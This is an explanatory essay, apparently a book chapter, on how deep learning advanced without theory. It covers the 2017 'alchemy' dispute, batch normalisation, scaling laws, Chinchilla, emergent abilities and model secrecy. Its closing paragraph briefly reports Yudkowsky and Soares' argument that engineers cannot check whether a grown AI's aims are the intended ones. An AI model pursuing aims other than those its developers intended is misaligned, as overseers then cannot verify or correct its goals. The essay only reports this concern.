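Understanding remained a value in these papers. Birhane and colleagues counted it separately, and many of the sentences they marked express a wish for more of it. One is about batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. By 2018 it was in use almost everywhere, but according to the paper, "the exact reasons for BatchNorm's effectiveness are still poorly understood".

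## The 2017 dispute over machine learning as alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, for a ten-year-old paper. The paper described a less computationally demanding substitute for methods like the support vector machine. The substitute passes the inputs through a layer of random functions and trains only the weights on their outputs. Rahimi gave the acceptance speech, which he and Recht used to argue that machine learning had become alchemy, with batch normalisation as one of their examples.

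### What Rahimi and Recht said

Rahimi acknowledged that alchemists developed useful ways of working metal, dyeing cloth and making glass. But they also believed they could turn lead into gold, and chemists later had to throw out most of their theories. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, but wanted systems that affect health care and public debate to be based on verified knowledge.

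One of Rahimi's examples was a two-layer network without activation functions, so its output was a linear function of its input. The right answers were also a linear function of the input, so some choice of weights would fit them perfectly. Gradient descent reduced the error quickly, then almost stopped improving well short of that fit. Another algorithm, Levenberg–Marquardt, fit the answers almost exactly.

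The right answers depended strongly on some combinations of inputs and extremely weakly on others. The ratio of the strongest effect to the weakest is called the condition number. To see why a high one slows training, suppose a network has two separate paths, each of which multiplies its own input by a weight *u* and then by a weight *v*. The product *uv* should be 1 on the first path and 0.00001 on the second, a condition number of 100,000. If *u* and *v* are equal and already nearly right, each step of gradient descent closes this share of the remaining gap:

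4 × learning rate × correct product

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first path closes 40% of its gap at each step. The second closes 0.0004%, so it needs about 170,000 steps to halve its gap. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this, because the first path never settles if the rate is above 0.5.

The condition number in the speech was 10²⁰, which a colleague thought was too high. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) reported similar behaviour at 10⁵ and explained why such failures are uncommon in practice. Researchers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can fit it, so the networks they keep are the ones that suit the algorithm. An algorithm that reduces training error faster may then do worse on test data. This makes the example less alarming for people who use standard networks, but it also means that an engineer cannot change the network or the training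 algorithm alone and expect the result to work.

Other examples concerned tiny changes in arithmetic. A computer rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. Rahimi and Recht cited two reports in which adding numbers in a different order had led training to a dramatically different solution.

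They withdrew a third example, in which a change in rounding had ruined a colleague's network. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, keeps a running average of past squared slopes and gives the old average a weight of 0.999. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. Someone found this ordinary software bug through routine debugging.

The speech included a nostalgic joke about the "rigor police", four colleagues known for strict standards, and many listeners took it as a call for more mathematics. Rahimi and Recht replied in the addendum that they mostly wanted better experiments. In their view, researchers had come to treat empirical work as "beating benchmarks" or trying things until something worked, whereas a physicist changes one thing at a time to explain a puzzling result. They wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that other people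 could build on. They called "because it worked" a justification of last resort, though they did not ask anyone to invent less.

### An earlier charge of alchemy

The comparison was more than fifty years old. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) traces it to a 1961 lecture series at MIT, where John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued that there was no real difference between tasks suited to people and tasks suited to machines. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote to the organisers that researchers like McCarthy should run the same risk as an alchemist trying to make gold: "obscurity until success". In 1965 Hubert, a philosopher, expanded the remarks into a report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

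Dreyfus was attacking symbolic AI, whose programs people could read. He thought its researchers had wrongly assumed that the brain works like a computer, and that a few early successes let them carry on regardless. The researchers he compared to alchemists understood their programs but, in his view, misunderstood the mind and so could not succeed. A working machine would have answered his criticism. Rahimi and Recht accepted that deep learning already worked, and complained that nobody could say why.

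### LeCun's reply

LeCun called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but said that inventing new methods is also an important goal and usually comes first. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and radio before information theory. He explained that theorists prefer simple phenomena and will not take on a complicated one until it has practical importance. Blaming the field for lacking a theory, he said, was like blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who began its theory.

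LeCun also thought the speech was dangerous, because he believed the same attitude had once led researchers to abandon neural networks. He compared people who use only methods they can analyse to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing the keys are somewhere else. His list of such methods included "1957-style random feature methods". This was probably a jab at the prize-winning paper, since Rosenblatt's perceptron had also trained only the weights after a fixed layer.

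*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, granted that LeCun had a point but defended searching under the streetlight. It argued that someone who wants to learn the terrain, and not just recover the keys, can sensibly start where it is easiest to see and work outwards.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that the problem was teaching, not theory. He wrote that LeCun had run more experiments than almost anyone and had probably built good intuitions from them. But the same work looked like magic to newcomers, because researchers discussed whole models rather than their small parts. Rahimi asked people with LeCun's skill to pass on what they knew in a form that others could check.

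By this point LeCun and Rahimi agreed on a lot. Neither wanted to stop using methods that lacked a theory, and LeCun had been arguing mainly against a demand that Rahimi and Recht had not made. They still disagreed about who should explain why the methods worked. LeCun told Rahimi to "fix it", and pointed to workshops he had organised to bring mathematicians into the field. Rahimi answered that Moritz Hardt had given him the same advice a year earlier, and that a small group could not make much progress.

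Rahimi had the stronger argument. A researcher who spends six months finding out why someone else's method works competes for jobs with people who spent that time raising a benchmark score. Reviewers and employers could fix this more easily than volunteers could.

### What engineers knew before thermodynamics

LeCun's dates are right. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and Carnot published his theory in 1824. But Newcomen had some science to work from. His engine condensed steam inside a cylinder to create a partial vacuum, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston down. Natural philosophers had been measuring that pressure since the 1640s.

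Watt knew even more. While repairing a small Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow in the 1760s, he measured its steam use and found that each stroke took several times the cylinder's volume. Most of the steam was wasted reheating metal that the previous stroke had cooled. Watt therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, which cut coal use by more than half. He had no general theory of heat engines, but he knew why his change worked because he had done the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi and Recht were asking for.

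The aeroplane is a similar case. The Wright brothers' early gliders produced much less lift than the published figures predicted. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small model wings, and used the results to design their later aircraft.

Thermodynamics eventually gave engineers something that measurement alone had not, a limit that applies to every possible engine:

greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

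The temperatures are in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C (373 K) and releases heat at 20 °C (293 K) can turn at most about 21% of the heat into work, however well it is built. Only hotter steam or a colder condenser can raise that limit. Deep learning has no result this general that engineers can use to work out which improvements are impossible.

People also died because boilers were poorly understood. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 explosions on American steamboats killed about 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848. Carnot's theory would not have saved many of them, because boiler makers and crews needed to know how strong heated iron is and what happens when the water runs low. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia studied these questions experimentally in the 1830s, with federal money. It also found evidence against a popular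 theory that water in overheated boilers broke down into explosive hydrogen. Congress did not pass an effective safety law until 1852.

The history of the steam engine supports LeCun's view that invention can come before theory, since if people had waited for Carnot, there would have been no engines to study. It is much less reassuring about deployment, because builders sold a dangerous machine for decades before anyone did the relevant experiments, even though those experiments did not depend on thermodynamics.

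### How batch normalisation works

Batch normalisation is a good test of the dispute because it was useful and popular and came with an explanation. A training program usually processes a small batch of examples at each step. For every unit, batch normalisation takes the unit's values across the batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread:

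normalised value = (value − batch average) ÷ batch standard deviation

Suppose a unit has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four examples. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in an earlier layer doubles the unit's values to 4, 8, 12 and 16, the normalised values stay the same. The program then multiplies them by one trainable number and adds another, so training can still set a scale that suits the task. If those numbers are 2 and 1, the next stage of the network receives −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68.

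*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), a paper from Google, introduced a method that let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. An ensemble of networks using the method had a top-5 error of 4.82% on ImageNet, lower than that of human raters.

They also offered a reason. Whenever training adjusts an early layer, the inputs to the later layers change, so the later layers have to keep adapting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift", and said that it slowed training and that normalising the inputs reduced it. The explanation is plausible, and other researchers soon repeated it as fact. In 2015, Noh, Hong and Han wrote that internal covariate shift was well known to make deep networks hard to train.

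Rahimi asked in the speech whether anyone had evidence that batch normalisation reduced this shift, or that reducing it would speed up training. He had also meant to say that the method "works amazingly well in practice", but according to the addendum, he left the sentence out in a moment of stage panic.

### The experiment with added noise

A group at MIT answered both questions within six months. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained three versions of a standard image network on CIFAR-10. The first had no batch normalisation and the second had it. The third added random noise after each normalisation, which shifted and stretched the values of every unit by a different amount at every training step.

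The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without, even though its layers had less stable inputs than those of the network without normalisation. If batch normalisation worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable, the noise should have removed its benefit. When the researchers added the same noise to the network without normalisation, it did not train at all.

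Santurkar and colleagues also ran a test that needed no noise, which avoids a possible objection from defenders of the 2015 explanation that each normalisation step cancels some of the noise from the step before. They measured how much the error's slopes for one layer changed when the program updated the layers before it, which shows more directly whether a layer has to keep adapting. The slopes changed at least as much with batch normalisation as without it. In a 25-layer linear network, the slopes hardly changed without normalisation. With it, the slopes before and after the update were almost unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

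The group's own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the error surface smoother. Training can take bigger steps on a smoother surface. In the earlier example with a single weight, where the error was (3 − 2*w*)², each step at a learning rate of 0.05 covered 40% of the distance to the lowest point. At a rate of 0.3, each step would overshoot and end 40% further from the lowest point than it began. On a surface with a quarter of the curvature, each step at that same rate would cover 60% of the distance.

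Measurements supported this. Early in training, the slopes of the normalised network were nearly a hundred times more stable as the researchers moved along the surface. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding one normalisation layer makes the surface less steep. Some other ways of rescaling the values left the layers' inputs less stable than no rescaling, but smoothed the surface and helped training about as much as batch normalisation did. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the benefits of batch normalisation might be "somewhat serendipitous".

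The case against the old explanation is stronger than the case for the new one. Smoothness accounts for faster training, but the normalised network also classified more test images correctly (83% compared with 80%), and the group could only conjecture why. In 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that batch normalisation makes the slopes explode at the start of training in very deep networks of a simple kind, so it can't always have a smoothing effect.

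The mistaken explanation did little harm to people who only wanted to use the method, since their networks trained faster whatever they believed. But it could mislead people trying to invent a better method into working on stabilising the inputs. The delay in testing the explanation is more telling, because the experiment used a common network and a small dataset, and anyone in the field could have done it in 2015. By the time Santurkar and colleagues did it, more than 6,000 papers had cited batch normalisation. The delay is a clear example of what Rahimi and Recht, whom the group thanked for comments on a draft, had complained about.

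### Improvements with the wrong explanation

Batch normalisation did improve the networks that used it, but other researchers were crediting their improvements to the wrong cause. A new model often differs from the old one in several ways, and its inventors may also have spent longer tuning its settings. Researchers usually check for this with an ablation study, removing one change at a time and measuring the effect on the score.

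In 2018 Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retested a series of language models whose inventors had credited their results to elaborate new designs. When all the models were tuned with equal care, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Chen, Bolton and Manning had similarly found in 2016 that simple models beat the complicated ones researchers had built for a reading comprehension test. A single sentence of the passage was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required more than one.

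More mathematics would not necessarily have helped. The paper that introduced Adam included a proof that it converges on convex problems, although people mainly use it on neural networks, whose error surfaces are not convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, and people went on using Adam.

These examples come from a field that was growing very fast and had too few experienced reviewers, and its own researchers corrected the mistakes. Ablation studies have limits too, since retraining a very large model without each part in turn may cost too much. But the examples weaken the defence that understanding can safely come later, because researchers who do not know which change caused an improvement may spend years developing the wrong one.

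Recht still saw value in benchmarks. His 2019 study of ImageNet found that models ranked in almost the same order on new test images as on the ones researchers had competed on for years. He later credited much of the field's progress to public tests and shared data and code, which let anyone copy a successful method and try to improve it. This is consistent with the speech, which objected to treating benchmark scores as the whole of empirical work.

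### Enchanted determinism

Campolo and Crawford worried more about what happens outside the field when experts call their own systems magical. They define enchanted determinism as a way of talking about deep learning that presents it as beyond present scientific knowledge yet accurate enough to reveal people's identities, emotions and character. They borrow from the sociologist Max Weber, who called modern life disenchanted because people believe they can in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning is an odd case for Weber's account because it consists entirely of calculation, yet its own experts cannot fully explain it.

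Their most worrying example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, who used photographs from a dating website to predict whether people were gay. An existing neural network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a logistic regression used those numbers to make the prediction. Given one photograph of each person, the model was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and said their results were consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation.

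The accuracy figures cannot support that theory, because the network might have been detecting how people groom themselves, pose or light a photograph for a dating site, none of which has anything to do with hormones. Not knowing what a network had learned was a reason to withhold it in the pneumonia study, but here it left room for a biological claim, untested by the data, about people whom some governments prosecute.

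Campolo and Crawford also argue that talk of magic shields the makers of these systems from responsibility. They have less evidence for this, because they quote many researchers and journalists who describe deep learning as mysterious but do not show that any company escaped liability as a result. Some of the people they quote, including Rahimi, used the language of magic to embarrass their colleagues into explaining more.

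### Evidence for a theory of deep learning

By 2026, Simon and colleagues could list much of the work that LeCun had told Rahimi to do. They admit that understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice. But they see a theory emerging from five kinds of research: simplified networks that people can solve exactly, calculations for networks of infinite size, simple laws that fit measurements, theories of training settings, and patterns that recur in very different networks. They call the theory learning mechanics, by analogy with the branch of physics that describes how forces move objects.

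One of the solved cases is a network with several layers and no cut-off, the same kind that Rahimi used in the speech. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues had worked out how such networks learn when the inputs and starting weights meet certain conditions. The networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Suppose three separate paths, like those in the earlier example, have correct products of 3, 1 and 0.1, and every weight starts at 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first path gets halfway to its correct product in about 20 steps, the second in about 50 and the third in about 350.

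In Rahimi's example, gradient descent is slow to learn weak patterns for a reason that people can calculate. The slowness may even be useful, because the weakest patterns in real data are often noise. This explanation also suggests that the field's trouble in 2017 was partly that researchers did not know or use theory that already existed.

Infinitely wide networks are less artificial than they sound, since physicists also calculate the behaviour of a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, and the answer is accurate for a real container. Theorists found that the result for neural networks depends on how they scale the output as the network grows. With one scaling, the units inside the network barely change during training, although the error still falls. With a smaller output, they change a lot and adapt to the data.

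The difference also appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly changed, but when they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units it was imitating. Work on this kind of scaling led to the method for carrying settings over from small models to large ones.

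This is the kind of progress Rahimi and Recht had asked for, with simple cases and predictions anyone can check, but it doesn't yet amount to a theory of the networks people use. Theorists can also solve some models that are closer to real networks, with a cut-off or another nonlinearity, but only by making simplifying assumptions about the data. Simon and colleagues say that each of these models captures only part of how nonlinear networks learn, and that no framework unites them. Their theory would also describe averages over a whole network, much as the theory of gases ignores individual molecules, so it would not explain a particular output, such as a diagnosis. They leave that to mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out the computations inside a trained network. They hope it will relate to their own subject as biology does to physics.

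### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026 mathematicians had a similar argument about their own subject. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. One signatory, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026).

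*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) accepts that AI can solve major open problems, but argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a company rushes to announce a solution and moves on to the next problem, it has met the benchmark, but the rest of this process may never happen.

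Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) disputes the idea that mathematicians share one primary goal. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong.

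Gowers's group at Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by first understanding how people do it. Language models then learned to prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of the main reasons for the project. Linguists had a similar experience when hidden Markov models outperformed their rules for recognizing speech. Gowers still thinks the way people find proofs is worth studying for its own sake.

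Two further replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would not age well. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and the proof classifying the finite simple groups is thousands of pages long, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen called understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and expected groups of mathematicians to interpret the AI proofs that seemed worth the effort.

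Nguyen's argument works better for mathematics than it would for a medical network. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematicians can safely build on a result that none of them understands, with a certainty that a test score can't provide. But the medallists worried mainly that people would stop learning from true theorems, which even a perfect check against false ones would not prevent.

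The economist Tyler Cowen shared some of the worry, expecting that fewer economists would internalize their subject's ways of thinking once an AI could supply the answers. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, still expected enormous benefits for economics, including many that nobody can foresee. He also noted that the signatories gave no argument for the declaration's claim that the outcome will largely depend on the people who control the technology.

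The other reply in Proofs and Prompts came from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agreed that mathematics is about understanding but found the declaration naive. He argued that nobody should be surprised that companies, which have commercial aims, want different things from mathematicians. Mathematicians had also spent decades rewarding output, he wrote, since departments count papers and citations when they hire. Doğan thought the medallists had wasted a chance to press universities and journals to change what they reward. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

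## Language models scaled up without a theory

Fifteen months after Rahimi and Recht asked researchers to find out why their methods worked, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that building human understanding into AI systems had mostly been a mistake. Companies soon spent heavily on language models, which are networks trained to continue a text. Developers could predict how much a larger model would improve on average, but they could not explain why it improved and often could not predict what it would be able to do.

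### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods using a lot of computation had beaten methods built on people's knowledge of the task. The program that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. Sutton also cited the success of hidden Markov models in speech recognition and of neural networks in computer vision.

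Sutton blamed researchers' habit of planning each project as if the available computing power were fixed, even though computing keeps getting cheaper. Within a fixed limit, building human knowledge into a program helps and is satisfying. Later that knowledge gets in the way, because it complicates the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

Sutton also claimed in the essay that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He therefore wanted researchers to build in only methods that can discover this complexity. He did not argue against examining what a trained system has learned, but if its contents are irredeemably complex, nobody should expect a simple account of them.

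The roboticist Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that deep learning still depended on human ingenuity, but in different places. People built convolution into vision networks, which would need vastly more computation to learn it from examples. People also design the training and label the data. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out.

Brooks was right about how much people contribute, and Sutton's own essay mentions that vision networks still use convolution. But this kind of knowledge does little to make a network easier to understand. Convolution does not specify what dogs look like, so knowing about it does not help anyone trace why a network called a picture a dog.

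Brooks also warned that only very large companies could afford to train such systems, and thought this unsustainable. The companies paid anyway.

### Predicting a model's loss

A language model receives text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 5% gives a loss of 3.0. Researchers average this loss over a large test text.

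Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. They found that, with plenty of training text, the loss depended on the number of parameters *N* in a simple way:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ *N*)^0.076

Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a cut of 16%.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Equivalent probability of the right token |
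|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the team had not trained a model that large. Returns diminish quickly, and halving the loss takes about 9,100 times as many parameters. Similar laws held for the amount of text and computation. The network's shape had little effect on the loss. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

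A company deciding whether to pay for a large model could train some small ones and use these laws to predict the large one's loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules, and hoped that someone would find the underlying theory. In an appendix they admitted that they did "not have a solid theoretical understanding" of any of their laws, and that without one it was hard to tell when to trust them. They knew that the laws had to fail at some scale, because the law for computation eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that this happens at roughly a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

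### The Chinchilla correction

According to the scaling laws, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built larger models without adding much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

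Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the recipe by training more than 400 models. They fitted the results with a formula in which *D* is the number of training tokens:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict a text. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. The two exponents came out nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the best split of the budget makes the two penalties equal as well, which gives

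*D* ÷ *N* = (*B* ÷ *A*)^(1/*α*)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an example in which *α* is 0.35 and *B* is 2.85 times *A*, which makes the best ratio about 20 tokens per parameter for any compute budget. The ratio comes from fitted numbers, and the formula does not explain why they have these values.

To test the new recipe, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as for Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, it answered 67.5% of the questions correctly, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

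Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier study had gone wrong because it used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made shorter training look worse than it was. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced most of the disagreement to other causes. The earlier study had not counted the computation in the network's last layer, and it had mishandled the warm-up period at the start of training, when the learning rate rises. Hoffmann and colleagues had made a real improvement, but their explanation of it was at best incomplete, as was the case with batch normalisation.

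Researchers found the mistake by measuring more carefully, without needing a theory. Still, for about two years developers had trained models like Gopher that were about four times too large for the computation available, because they trusted a trend they could not explain. Chinchilla also qualifies Sutton's lesson, since it outperformed Gopher with no more computation because its designers knew more about how to use it.

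Developers now often deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because they pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Under the 20-token rule, the same computation would have produced a model with about 78 billion parameters, which would cost nearly ten times as much to run. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues collected figures for 257 models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026). Among models that use all their parameters on every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

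Researchers now fit curves to later stages of training as well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a law for dividing computation between learning from text and reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. The study does not establish that the law holds for larger budgets.

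### Two theories of the scaling laws

By 2026 researchers had conflicting theories of why the loss falls so regularly. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the correlations between words in the training text. A model can learn from a word 50 tokens back only if the text has enough examples to tell a real correlation from chance. Chance correlations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of text. If real correlations halve whenever the distance doubles, then four times as much text halves the chance correlations and lets the model use words twice as far back.

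In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the avoidable uncertainty about the next token is proportional to the length of the usable context raised to the power −0.325, so doubling the context removes about 20% of that uncertainty. In general, the loss falls in proportion to the amount of training text raised to the power −*γ*/(2*β*), where *γ* measures how fast context reduces uncertainty and *β* measures how fast correlations fade with distance. Researchers measured *γ* and *β* for TinyStories and a set of Wikipedia articles, and the predictions closely matched the losses of models trained on those texts.

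Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponent is about one third whatever the text. They attribute this to softmax, the step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the probabilities approach the right answers, the slopes that drive training shrink in a regular way. On this view, the statistics of the text mainly change the multipliers in the formula.

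Liu and Gore point out that the Chinchilla study found an exponent of 0.28 for data, and that a later re-analysis of the same experiments found 0.37. One third lies between these figures, but experiments that can yield both are weak evidence for any exact value. A better test would be to train large models on texts with very different statistics and check whether the exponent changes. Cagnetta and colleagues did this on only two small datasets. Either theory would also describe only averages, as the learning mechanics of Simon and colleagues does.

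### Did abilities appear suddenly?

In 2020 GPT-3 turned out to do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for, an ability nobody could have predicted from a curve of falling loss. A user could type three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, and the model would often supply the French. Its weights did not change, so anything it learned from the examples was learned while processing the prompt.

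*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, scores on a test of simple arithmetic were close to zero for versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply at that size.

Another of their examples shows how hard it was to interpret a failure. When shown one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the network's design or training, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign. If researchers had known how these models compare meanings, they might have known whether to change the design or just build a bigger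 model.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that emergent abilities appear because of "the researcher's choice of metric", in a paper that *Emergence* (2025) quotes at length. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If the test gives no credit for a partly correct answer, steady progress looks like a sudden jump:

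| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved steadily among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they also found jumps on classification tasks, where there are no partly correct answers to ignore.

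Some later results fit the metric explanation well. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), models scored near zero on a set of puzzles up to a certain amount of training computation, beyond which the stronger ones did much better. A regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how the best ones would do on every intermediate step. It failed only on the last step, which in one set of puzzles was a simple division. The study suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

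Other jumps remain when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability models assigned to the right answer on multiple-choice tests. This measure can rise gradually, but it too rose sharply only after the training loss had fallen below a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. Like the limits Minsky and Papert proved for perceptrons, this one does not depend on how researchers score the task.

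So the metric creates some of the jumps but not all of them. Even where it does, the explanation is of limited use for forecasting. To predict the jump in the table, someone would have to think of testing that task, then measure smaller models' accuracy on each digit. Wei and colleagues noted that people probably do not know all the tasks that language models can already do.

### Secrecy as a second source of opacity

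In 2020 OpenAI's researchers published the sizes of their models, the source of their training text and their training settings. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, data or training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI did report that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It plotted loss against computation on a scale that set GPT-4's computation to 1, which hid the actual amount.

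This secrecy is a separate problem from not understanding how the models work. OpenAI's own staff knew everything the report left out and still could not trace how GPT-4 reached an answer. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3, but having them does not explain how the model works. A company could quickly disclose what it withholds, but it cannot understand its model just by deciding to. Secrecy does make the models harder to understand, because outside researchers cannot examine weights they do not have.

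*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. New criteria and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but some of it reflected less disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, no longer disclosed its training computation and energy use, as it had in 2024.

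IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computation, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released their models' weights but averaged only 30, so releasing weights did not guarantee openness about the rest.

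Developers still disclosed only some information about their models in 2026. The survey by Huang and colleagues could include only models whose developers state both their size and the amount of training text, and most of its examples have downloadable weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A token count, such as 15 trillion, also doesn't show which texts a model was trained on.

### "Grown" more than built

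People who disagree sharply about AI describe these systems in similar words. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2025 essay on interpretability that they are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credited to his colleague Chris Olah. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, titled a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". They argue that engineers understand the process that produces an AI but not the AI itself. If engineers did not write a system's aims into it, they cannot look those aims up to check that they are the intended ones.

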